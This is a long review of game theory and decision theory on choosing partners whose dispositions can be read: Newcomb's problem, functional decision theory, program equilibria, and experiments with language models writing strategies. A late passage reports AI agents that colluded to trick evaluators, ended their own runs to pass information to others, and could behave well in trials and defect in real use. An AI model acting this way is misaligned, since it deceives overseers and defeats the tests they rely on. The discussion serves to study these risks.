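Frank (2005) replied in the same issue. He had earlier proposed that economists may add tastes other than self-interest to their models only if those tastes plausibly don't stop people from acquiring resources in a competitive environment. By that standard, Fehr and Fischbacher were right to look at earnings as well as accuracy. But in Frank's theory, cooperators gain by choosing their partners, so an experiment tests it fairly only if people can turn partners down.

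The finding that people predict better than chance has held up fairly well when they can talk first. The economist Jeannette Brosig replicated it even after leaving out predictions about people who had said they would defect. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined three new studies with data from two earlier replications and again found that predictions were better than chance. In an experiment by the psychologist David DeSteno and colleagues (2012), strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's behaviour better than strangers who had chatted online. They didn't yet know that they would play a game, so unlike applicants at an interview, they had no reason to put on an act.

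People do much worse when they have only a photograph. Bastian Jaeger and colleagues (2022) asked students to decide whether to trust strangers, or to predict how trustworthy they were, from pictures of their faces. The students could earn money by being right, but their judgements were unrelated to how the strangers had behaved. Other researchers have reported links between faces and cooperation, so the question is still open. The evidence that people can detect trustworthiness is stronger when they have talked to each other, and they may be relying on what the other person said.

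People may even tend to trust the wrong partners. In the experiments in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, players more often rejected partners who intended to cooperate than partners who intended to defect. The paper discusses a possible arms race in human evolution between the ability to read others and the ability to manipulate them, in which one ability could outpace the other. If defectors gain more from being accepted than cooperators do, they have more reason to make a good impression.

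Binmore (2006), a long-standing critic of Gauthier, also doubts that people can reliably signal their dispositions through involuntary facial expressions. He describes a "weary sense of déjà vu" at seeing such arguments revived.

There is better evidence that people respond to emotional expressions than that these expressions are reliable. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, people made offers in an ultimatum game while watching a film clip of an angry or neutral face. The clip came with a written threat and a demand for either an equal split or 70% of the money. The angry face led people to offer more when the demand was for 70%, but made no difference when it was for an equal split, which was believable anyway. This fits Frank's and Hirshleifer's account of anger, but someone who fakes anger well could profit from the same response.

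### Willing partners and able partners

Goetz's critics had said that an employer might care more about ability than devotion. In many experiments, though, people give up some money to have a well-meaning partner. *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions* (Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which participants chose between someone who gave away a large share of a small sum and someone who gave a larger amount but a smaller share of what they had. A sizable proportion, sometimes a majority, chose the first, even when they knew they would probably earn less.

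Dhaliwal and colleagues explain this by considering what the choice reveals about the chooser. In their model, two people meet repeatedly, and in each round each can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit. An able partner gives a larger benefit, b_a, but the relationship lasts for fewer rounds on average, n_a. A willing partner gives a smaller benefit, b_w, for more rounds, n_w. Partners stop cooperating with anyone who defects. A cooperator should therefore choose the willing partner if

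n_w(b_w − c) > n_a(b_a − c).

Suppose c is 1, the able partner gives 5 for two rounds, and the willing partner gives 3 for five rounds. A cooperator gets 2 × (5 − 1) = 8 from the able partner or 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 from the willing one. A defector benefits for only one round before his partner retaliates, so he gets 5 from the able partner or 3 from the willing one. Only a cooperator would choose the willing partner, so the choice is evidence to observers that the person cooperates, which gives cooperators an additional reason to make it.

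The researchers tested this in nine experiments, seven of them preregistered. People who valued willingness over ability were more generous in an economic game and scored lower on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. Choosing a willing partner also made people more likely to be chosen themselves. Even those who picked the able partner preferred others who had picked the willing one.

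The same reputational benefit gives people a reason to exaggerate. Dhaliwal and colleagues note that people often claim to value niceness in friends, but may pass over nice people for more popular or attractive ones. They may also claim to dislike exploitative colleagues but keep working with them if they are talented or powerful enough. Employers' statements about character are therefore weak evidence of whom they will hire.

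These experiments support Goetz's claim that many choosers look for goodwill, but not his claim that they look for irrationality. A willing partner could be an altruist who calculates carefully. To test whether people distrust calculation itself, researchers have to compare two partners who perform the same act of kindness, only one of whom first worked out what they would give up.

### Cooperating without looking

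Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak (2015) devised a game that shows why someone might object to a partner who calculates. In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope with the size of his temptation to defect, low or high, written inside. He chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or defects. The second player sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

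Suppose the first player gets 1 whenever he cooperates. He gets 2 by defecting if the temptation is low, which happens 80% of the time, and 10 if it is high. If the second player doesn't leave, there is an 80% chance of another round. The first player can then expect 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 from a relationship in which he always cooperates.

If he opens the envelope and finds a temptation of 10, he will take it, because 10 is more than 5, and the second player knows this. If she gains 1 from each act of cooperation and loses 10 from each defection, she loses an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 per round with a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low. She therefore does better to leave anyone who looks, even if he has cooperated so far.

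If the first player expects her to leave when he looks, he will keep the envelope closed. Looking and then taking whatever is there would bring him 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 on average, while cooperating without looking is worth 5. More generally, he can keep cooperating without looking if the relationship is worth more than the average temptation. To keep cooperating after looking, he would need it to be worth more than the largest temptation.

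In real life, a friend who agrees to help before hearing how long it will take has left the envelope closed. So has an employee who doesn't find out how much a competitor would pay for the firm's plans.

Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) tested whether people use this kind of behaviour to show that they are trustworthy. In their first experiment, participants could check the exact cost of helping someone before deciding whether to do it. In the second, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both experiments, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted the uncalculating helpers more than those who calculated first, and the uncalculating helpers did prove more trustworthy.

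This is closer to the evidence Goetz needs than the experiments on willing partners are. Both kinds of helper helped, so the observers were responding to how people decided as well as to what they did. But the participants also changed how they decided when someone was watching, so at least some of them could apparently have calculated and chose not to.

### Calculating when not to calculate

The first player in the envelope game can be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and he needs no emotion or bias to leave the envelope closed. In a decision that affects nobody else, free information can't make such an agent worse off on average, since he can always ignore it. But in the envelope game, looking makes him worse off because his partner can see that he has looked.

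Refusing to look can still tell the partner how much the first player values the relationship, even if both of them are entirely selfish. Suppose the first player privately expects to move away soon, so that the chance of another round is only 50%. The relationship is then worth 2 to him, and he would rather open the envelope and take the average of 3.6. A player who valued the relationship enough would leave the envelope closed, so the partner can tell the two apart by whether they look.

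Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, extend this approach to emotions. They propose using rationality and game theory to explain emotions, and note that many scholars instead use emotions to explain irrational behaviour. On this reading, a scowl can be a sensible move in a negotiation because it makes a threat credible.

Another explanation doesn't require anyone to see the emotion. Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) simulated agents that had to guess whether they would meet a partner again. An agent that mistakes a one-shot encounter for a repeated one risks being exploited once, while an agent that makes the opposite mistake loses a whole series of exchanges. Suppose the first mistake loses the agent 1 point and the second loses it 10. The agent then does better on average by cooperating whenever the probability of meeting again is above 1/11, or about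 9%, so it should cooperate even if it is 85% sure it will never see its partner again. An observer who knew that the encounter was one-shot might call this irrational, although the agent had made the best use of what it knew.

These explanations work well for people who expect others to watch them or who may meet again. They are less help to an employer who wants to know what an applicant will do when he is alone in the office on his last day. If he leaves envelopes closed only because someone might see him, he will open one that day. Frank's theory was meant for such cases, and it requires a conscience that works even when nobody is looking.

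A conscience may not be enough either. Suppose guilt is as bad as losing 6, and the employee faces the temptations from the envelope game just once, in private. Defecting gains him 1 more than cooperating when the temptation is low and 9 more when it is high, so guilt will stop him only when the temptation is low. An employer with valuable secrets would be safer with someone who never thinks about what the secrets would sell for. She may learn something from how a candidate has made decisions in the past, but the experiments give her little reason to trust her reading of his face.

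## Agents whose decision procedure can be predicted or read

Decision theorists have argued for more than fifty years about how an agent should choose when someone has already predicted its choice. Most of the argument concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a woman standing in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice, putting $1,000,000 in box B if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and leaving it empty otherwise.

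The predictor is a chooser who inspects. She works out how someone will decide and rewards the people she expects to pass up $1,000. On average, people who take one box get

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

and people who take both get

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

With these sums, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for one-boxers to do better on average.

The expected utility formula doesn't settle whether the woman should take one box. It uses the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the agent does a certain act, and that supposition can be understood in two ways. In evidential decision theory, the agent asks how likely the outcome would be if she learned that she had done the act. If the woman learned that she had taken one box, she could be almost certain that box B was full, so she takes one box.

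Under causal decision theory, she judges each act by what it would cause. The predictor has gone, and nothing she does now can change what is in box B. If the probability that the box is full is p, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So she takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1981) defended causal decision theory by arguing that problems like this one unfairly punish rational behaviour. One-boxers end up richer because their box B was full. A two-boxer who found box B empty still took all the available money, and would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality, and the reward doesn't make one-boxers any more rational. Goetz could agree, since he also thinks that choosers reward irrational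 people. He differs from the causal theorists mainly in thinking that this is bad news for rationality.

### Choosing as if choosing for one's predictor too

Evidential decision theory has its own difficult case. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer that only 1% of other people get. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. In its standard form, evidential decision theory implies that she shouldn't smoke, because learning that she smoked would be evidence that she had the lesion. But her choice doesn't affect whether she has the lesion, so she would give up a harmless pleasure without reducing her risk of cancer.

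Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. In functional decision theory, the agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results wherever someone computes that function. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will show the same if it works, though neither affects the other. The predictor has a model of the agent's decision-making, so when the agent imagines deciding to take one box, she also imagines the predictor expecting it. The lesion contains no such model, so she can smoke without worrying about the lesion.

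An agent who follows causal decision theory would see a difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking case if asked before the prediction is made. She would gladly sign a binding contract to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill box B, but she would never sign a contract not to smoke. An agent who follows functional decision theory takes one box without a contract.

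Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that philosophers have wrongly defined an agent's transparency as the visibility of her beliefs, dispositions or intentions. He defines it as being open to reliable prediction. On this definition, Parfit's hitchhiker faces a Newcomb problem in which the million-dollar box is already open, because he is already home when he decides whether to pay for the ride. Greene proposes that an agent should follow the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning, rather than pick the best act at each moment. The agent still aims to maximise, but she judges her options from an earlier time, and a hitchhiker who decides this way gets home.

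Functional decision theory is harder to accept when the bad outcome has already happened. Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000, but she starts it and sends a blackmail letter only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory pay when the letter arrives, so she blackmails them. An agent who follows functional decision theory refuses even after the letter arrives, so the blackmailer rarely sends one.

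Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Someone who would refuse then loses an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, while someone who would pay loses $1,000 every time. If she made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, it would be better to be someone who pays.

### Whether functional decision theory does better

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed a version of the paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never face such a situation again. Refusing seems insane to him. The victim would have been less likely to be blackmailed if she were the kind of person who refuses, but she already has been, so she can no longer choose to avoid it.

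Schwarz also questions whether agents who follow functional decision theory really do better. Among people who have been blackmailed, those who pay $1 do better than those who refuse, but among everyone a blackmailer might consider, those who would refuse may do better. The first comparison takes the agent's situation as given, while the second counts her character as partly responsible for it. Schwarz thinks the first is closer to the right test of a decision theory. The second seems more useful for studying how agents fare when others choose them, because being chosen is one way an agent's character determines the situations she faces.

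Schwarz describes a case in which even the second comparison looks bad for functional decision theory. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So, following the theory, he has children and is miserable, although nothing he does can affect whether he was born. According to Schwarz, the theory goes wrong because it has him consider what would follow from everyone's use of the theory, not just from his own disposition.

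The theory also has a technical gap. The woman in front of the boxes has to suppose that her decision function gives an output that it doesn't give, which is like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz knows of no good account of how to assign probabilities under such a supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide one. Until somebody does, the theory's recommendations are fairly clear in these examples but not in general.

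If Schwarz had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build "a CDT agent who cares what happens to others". His example is a pair of identical twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish twin who follows causal decision theory (CDT) confesses. A twin who minds her sister's years as much as her own considers the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise, so staying silent is never worse for her. Similarly, a proud person who would rather suffer than give in to a blackmailer is safe from most blackmailers, without any new theory of rationality. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such cases practically never occur.

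This is the same choice as in the hitchhiker case, between changing what an agent wants and changing how it decides. Either should satisfy Goetz's critics. A designer who can do both would presumably pick whichever is easier to get right and easier for other agents to recognise.

### Fair and unfair tests

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows evidential decision theory and nothing to anyone else, but they set such cases aside as unfair. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem, and unfair if it depends on how the agent decides. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition because the predictor will fill the box for anyone who predictably takes only that box, even out of superstition. The problem would be unfair if the predictor scanned people's brains and punished those who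 followed causal decision theory, whatever they were going to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than its rivals. Schwarz replies that they have tailored the standard of fairness to their theory. When the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses, her payoff depends on what is already in box B as well as on what she does, and a causal decision theorist would call that unfair.

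For any decision procedure X, there could be a chooser who reads agents' procedures and penalises those that use X. Such a chooser could pay £100 to every agent that doesn't use X and nothing to any agent that does. Agents that use X would then come last, however clever X is. If they foresaw this and switched, the chooser could withhold the money from anyone who had ever used X. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because it constructs a case to defeat each item on a list. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) applies it to strategies that can read one another, arguing that for any strategy there could be another that recognises it exactly and treats it differently from the rest. A strategy can therefore be the best against a particular group of competitors, but not against every possible one.

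A chooser can rig a test against a particular agent even by looking only at what agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an agent and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. The original agent always loses, since it always does what its copy does. The problem seems unfair to that agent, even though only acts affect the result, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet say precisely what makes it unfair.

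The diagonal argument establishes a true but uninteresting version of Goetz's claim, that some possible chooser will reject rational agents. Other possible choosers will reject irrational agents, left-handed agents, or agents who decide by the first letter of each option. Goetz's claim is worth arguing about only if the choosers people are likely to meet reject rational agents.

### Which of Goetz's choosers run a fair test

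The God in Goetz's first counterexample penalised people for being rational, so the test was unfair. The employer he describes wants hard work, and she considers an applicant's bias only as evidence of how hard he will work. Her test has a fair aim, though it may be unfair in practice.

Suppose a selfish applicant in the earlier hiring example, where the wage is 30, follows functional decision theory. He has no rivals and knows that the employer can read his whole decision procedure, so he chooses the policy that is best for him given that she will know it before she hires. She won't hire him if he would do no work. His best policy is to work at a level just above 3, which gives her a small profit and leaves him with about 25.5. An applicant who put a weight (w) of 0.3 on the employer's profit would keep almost exactly the same amount, but this applicant puts no weight on it. Rivals of the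 same kind would push his level of work up to about 7.75, as they did with the applicants who could change their characters.

If the employer can measure only w, she can't distinguish a selfish applicant whose policy of working hard would serve her well from someone who would do nothing. Both have a w of 0, so she turns both away. The scan also removes the first applicant's reason for having that policy. Working hard would no longer affect whether she hired him, so he would do nothing if she took him on by mistake. Her low opinion of selfish applicants would then be correct, but partly because of how she tested them.

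Goetz's boss would still prefer someone self-sacrificing, who works at level 10 and ends up 20 worse off. The selfish applicant could also be someone who would work at level 10, but he chooses not to, and loses only the post, because working at that level would leave him worse off than not being hired.

Someone choosing a partner may differ from other choosers by caring about his reasons as well as his actions. She might want him to visit her in hospital because he loves her, not because he has worked out that people who make such visits do better in life. If she could see that his reason was the second, she might reject him even though he would have made every visit. Her test is unfair in the technical sense, because it depends on more than what he would do, but it is hardly unreasonable. A selfish man would fail it whatever decision theory he followed. A man who loves her can maximise expected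 utility and still pass, so even here the result depends on what he wants.

### Programs that read each other

Economists and computer scientists have used computer programs to define exactly what it means to read a decision procedure. Instead of choosing an act, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then outputs an act. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace this idea to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988), among others. Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player could gain by submitting a different one while the others stayed the same.

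In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching. But if two people write the program separately and one adds a space, the programs will defect against each other and get 1 each, even though the difference between them is trivial.

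Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014) found a more robust method. Their program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the rules of proof are sound, meaning they prove only true statements, the program never cooperates with one that defects, so its author never gets 0.

When two such programs meet, they both cooperate. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If there were a proof of it, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This can be proved from the code alone, so by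 Löb's theorem there is a proof that both cooperate, which the programs find and act on.

A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, work with a version that considers only proofs up to a certain length. Andrew Critch and colleagues had already shown that two copies of such a program still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have formalized the theory so that a computer can check it. The method still requires proving things about the opponent, which may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network.

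### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld (2019) replaced proof with simulation. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move. If ε were zero, two of these programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 0.1, the chain stops after an average of nine simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier program copies that move, so two such programs always cooperate.

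The program cooperates 10% of the time with an opponent that always defects, so that opponent gets an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, whereas it would get 3 by cooperating.

| Opponent | Opponent's average points | Program's average points |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Cooperates half the time | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Another copy of the program | 3 | 3 |

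More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability c faces a program that cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9c, and can expect 1.4 + 2.5c − 0.9c² points. This rises until c = 1, so the best reply is to cooperate every time. For other values of ε, the same calculation shows that full cooperation is the best reply as long as ε is no more than one-third. In the repeated game, Tit for Tat could sustain cooperation if the chance of another round was at least two-thirds. The two limits correspond because, as Oesterheld proved, these programs behave like players in a repeated game, with the simulations taking the place of earlier rounds.

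Selfish players can therefore cooperate in a one-shot encounter if each can read how the other decides, without having to do anything that is a mistake in the game they are playing. The proof-based program can't be exploited, and Oesterheld's can be exploited only slightly, since its author gets 0.9 against a defector instead of the 1 she would get by defecting. Binmore's objection to Gauthier applies here too, because this is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. But a chooser who can inspect agents is offering them the new game.

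### Bad equilibria and incompatible programs

Cooperation is possible in these games but not guaranteed. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can't get more than 1, so it is also an equilibrium for both players to submit that program. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium in which players of the original game choose definite acts is still an equilibrium when they choose programs.

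There are many more between the two extremes. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, provided each gets at least the minimum the others could hold him to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. Suppose Ann's program always cooperates and Bill's defects half the time, and each always defects if the other's program isn't the expected one. Being readable protects Ann from getting nothing, but she still averages only 1.5 while Bill averages 4. She can't do better by switching programs, because she would then get at most 1.

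Bill also needs Ann's program to be compatible with his. If each of them submits a program that defects unless its owner gets the larger share, both programs will defect, and they get 1 each. Two agents can both be willing to reciprocate and still fail to cooperate because they disagree about what counts as reciprocating.

Simulation gets harder with more than two players. If a program simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, the number of simulations multiplies. With ε at 0.1, each simulation starts another 1.8 on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. These programs can then reach any payoffs the players could achieve together that give each player more than the minimum.

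Programs that decide by simulating each other can't always sustain cooperation unless they share random numbers. Cooper and colleagues use the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all of them cooperate. A pirate can instead defect by trying to run off with 14, or hire a lawyer. Any two pirates who hire one can enforce a split of 9 each. If the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time, the others will see it defect in only three-quarters of their simulations, and they can't tell whether it will defect on this occasion. Even if they punish as harshly as they can, the first pirate averages about 10.7 pieces, which is more than the 10 from cooperating, so equal shares are not an equilibrium.

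All of this assumes that programs see one another's full code. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program has only a belief about which opponent it faces. If that belief is the same for every opponent, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged as more successful programs became more common.

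Whether information about an opponent supports cooperation depends on which programs it distinguishes. Suppose a program receives only the name of the company that made its opponent. A company whose program cooperates with cooperators could then get 5 instead of 3 by replacing it with one that always defects, because the opponent's program couldn't detect the change. Since every company could do this, the name would be no reason to cooperate. Employers who judge applicants by their university have a similar but milder problem, because applicants can't quickly change where they studied.

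### Experiments with language models

For a long time, people who wrote programs for these games struggled to use the other side's code. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The three most successful programs ignored it and played at random. Language models can now write and read such programs, and researchers have begun to test how well they do both.

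Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers removed the comments and disguised the names so that the models couldn't guess from labels. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when only the strategies' names were disguised, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that involved chance were harder to predict. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and later ones would probably do better.

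The researchers then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each of ten stages, the model saw the code its opponent had used in the previous stage and wrote a new program, which played ten rounds. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own points, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

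Agents of every kind generally scored highest when paired with the cooperative ones. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types became more common, cooperative and deceptive agents could each take over and remain stable. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain maximisers displaced the other two kinds.

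These results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they may appear. The programs played ten rounds at a time, so they could reciprocate by reacting to the opponent's earlier moves, and they largely did. They used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as they settled on variants of Tit for Tat.

Glass tested a one-shot game in which one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps everything. Each strategy is a short document in plain English, and a language model reads both players' documents to determine what the dictator's strategy implies. Points grow more slowly than the units received, so 30 units are worth 3.43 points and 60 are worth 4.11. A dictator who shares therefore gives up 0.68 points, while the other player gains 3.43, about five times as much.

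Nine strategies each played dictator to all nine, including themselves.

| Strategy | What it does as dictator | How many of the nine shared with it | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | shares with those who would share with it | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | shares with cooperators, unless they also share with takers | 7 | 59.0 |
| Generous | always shares | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | never shares | 1 | 40.4 |

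The selfish strategy came last because only the generous one shared with it. An author who cared only about his own points should have submitted a strategy like Mirror. Glass had two other models judge the same games. One agreed with the first model on 79 of the 81 decisions, and the other on 78.

Still, this is a single-author preprint, and its mix of strategies put the selfish one at a disadvantage, because seven of the nine responded to what they read. If all the others had been selfish, it would have done as well as any strategy could. The judging model also carried out every strategy as written, so no player could promise to share and then keep the money. When Mirror met itself, sharing and taking were equally consistent with its rule, and the judge picked sharing, which helped Mirror.

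Inspecting a language model is much harder than inspecting what it writes. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like source code, so inspectors mostly give it trial tasks and watch what it does. Oesterheld's program judges opponents in the same way, and the method works only if an agent can't tell a trial from the real thing. Cooper and colleagues design their simulations so that the simulated programs can't. An agent that could tell would cooperate in every simulation and then defect, getting 5 against Oesterheld's program and leaving it with 0. Some AI agents already seem to pay attention to the test as well as the task. Duclaux and colleagues cite 2026 reports by OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation METR on agents that worked together to trick the evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others. If agents like these pass a trial,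 they may only have recognised it. A chooser would have to make her trials indistinguishable from real work, or rely on the agent's reputation from real work instead of inspection.

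## Which preferences survive when others can see them

The author of a program can decide how it will treat other programs, but people have much less control over their own characters. They get most of their tastes from their genes, their parents and the people they imitate. Economists have therefore asked which preferences would spread through a population if others could see and respond to them.

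A traditional answer is that competition favours whoever maximises material payoff. Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) argued that firms that fail to maximise profits will lose out to rivals that do, even if none of the firms deliberately maximises anything. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) developed the indirect evolutionary approach, a method for testing such arguments. Individuals inherit preferences that determine how they act, rather than inheriting an act, such as defecting, as they do in standard evolutionary game theory. Their acts determine everyone's material payoffs, and the preferences that bring higher material payoffs become more common.

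In the £10 ultimatum game, if proposers can see which responders would resent an unfair offer and refuse it, those responders get £5 while responders who want only money get £1, so resentment spreads. If proposers can't tell them apart, both kinds receive the same offers, and resentful responders do worse whenever they turn down a low one.

### Why a small visible bias pays

This example depends on a particular game and a particular taste, but Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) proved a much more general result in *What to Maximize If You Must*. In almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every way of distorting a player's material payoff, some amount of distortion raises the payoff the player actually gets, provided the other player can see the distortion.

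In their model, each player chooses a number x, such as how much to produce. Player i's material payoff is Π, but she maximises Π + B, where B might represent altruism, spite, a concern for status or overconfidence. The number τ measures how strong the distortion is, and B is zero when τ is zero. If an unbiased player acquires a slight distortion, her material payoff f changes at the rate

df/dτ = (∂Π/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dτ) + (∂Π/∂xⱼ)(dxⱼ/dτ).

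The first term is the direct effect of the change in her own behaviour, which is zero because an unbiased player is already at the top of her payoff curve, where the curve is flat. The second term is the effect of the other player's response, and it is hardly ever zero. A slight distortion therefore raises or lowers her payoff, depending on its direction.

Their main example can describe two firms with similar products. Each firm's profit is (a − b·xⱼ − xᵢ)·xᵢ, where xᵢ is its own output and xⱼ is its rival's. If a is 1, b is 0.5 and profits are in millions of pounds, two unbiased firms each produce 0.4 and earn (1 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.16, or £160,000.

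Suppose one firm is overconfident and thinks each unit will earn 0.01 more than it really will. If its rival didn't respond, the firm would produce 0.405 and lose £25. But the rival sees that the firm will produce more, and cuts its own output slightly. That cut earns the overconfident firm about £267, roughly ten times what the mistake costs it. Doubling the overconfidence would double the benefit but quadruple the cost, so only a limited amount of overconfidence is profitable.

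Heifetz and colleagues show that the population settles at an overconfidence of b²a/(4 + 2b − b²), which is about 0.053 with these numbers. The table gives a firm's profit when it is unbiased or overconfident by that amount.

| | Rival unbiased | Rival overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased** | £160,000 | £154,400 |
| **Overconfident** | £160,700 | £155,100 |

Overconfidence is more profitable whether or not the rival is overconfident, so unbiased firms die out. Yet two overconfident firms earn about £155,000 each, less than the £160,000 each that two unbiased firms earn. The firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, except that they inherit their level of confidence instead of choosing it.

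If b is −0.5, each firm's output makes the other's more profitable, as when one makes printers and the other makes ink. The population now settles at an overconfidence of about 0.091, and each firm earns about £463,000, compared with £444,000 if both were unbiased. An overconfident firm produces more in both cases, but a competitor responds by producing less, while a maker of complementary goods responds by producing more.

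The theorem also covers altruism, but it doesn't imply that altruism is profitable. Suppose one firm gives some weight to its rival's profit, and the rival is selfish and can see this. With b at 0.5, a firm with a weight of 0.1 earns £159,400, less than a selfish firm would. A spiteful firm with a weight of −0.1 earns £160,400, because the rival expects it to produce more and so produces less. With b at −0.5, the altruistic firm gains, earning about £445,700 instead of £444,400. In this model, visible concern for others raises a firm's profit when they respond by doing more of something that helps it, and lowers its profit when they respond by taking more of the market.

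Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, give conditions under which a population that starts with every degree of bias will converge on a single degree. They relate the result to Schelling's work on commitment and to the strategic use of delegates. A firm's owner could get the same advantage by hiring an overconfident manager.

The theorem requires players who can adjust their behaviour by small amounts, which they can't do in many of the games philosophers discuss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, someone who gives the other player's points a weight of 0.1 still does best to defect, whatever the other does. Her slight altruism doesn't change how she plays, so nobody responds to it and she gains nothing from it. Only a larger change in preferences can make a difference in such games.

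### Which outcomes are stable

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied two-player games in which people meet at random and may have any preferences. They asked which outcomes are stable, meaning roughly that a few newcomers with different preferences can't enter the population and earn more than the people already there. When everyone can see everyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, in the sense that no other way of playing would yield a higher average material payoff if everyone adopted it.

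The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates why. Suppose everyone is selfish, so everyone defects and gets 1. Then a few newcomers arrive who, like Gauthier's constrained maximisers, get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else. If they make up a share s of the population, they average 1 + 2s, while selfish players still average 1. Even a few newcomers are slightly ahead, and their lead grows as they spread.

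Unconditional cooperators can't take their place, because they would cooperate even with someone they could see was a defector.

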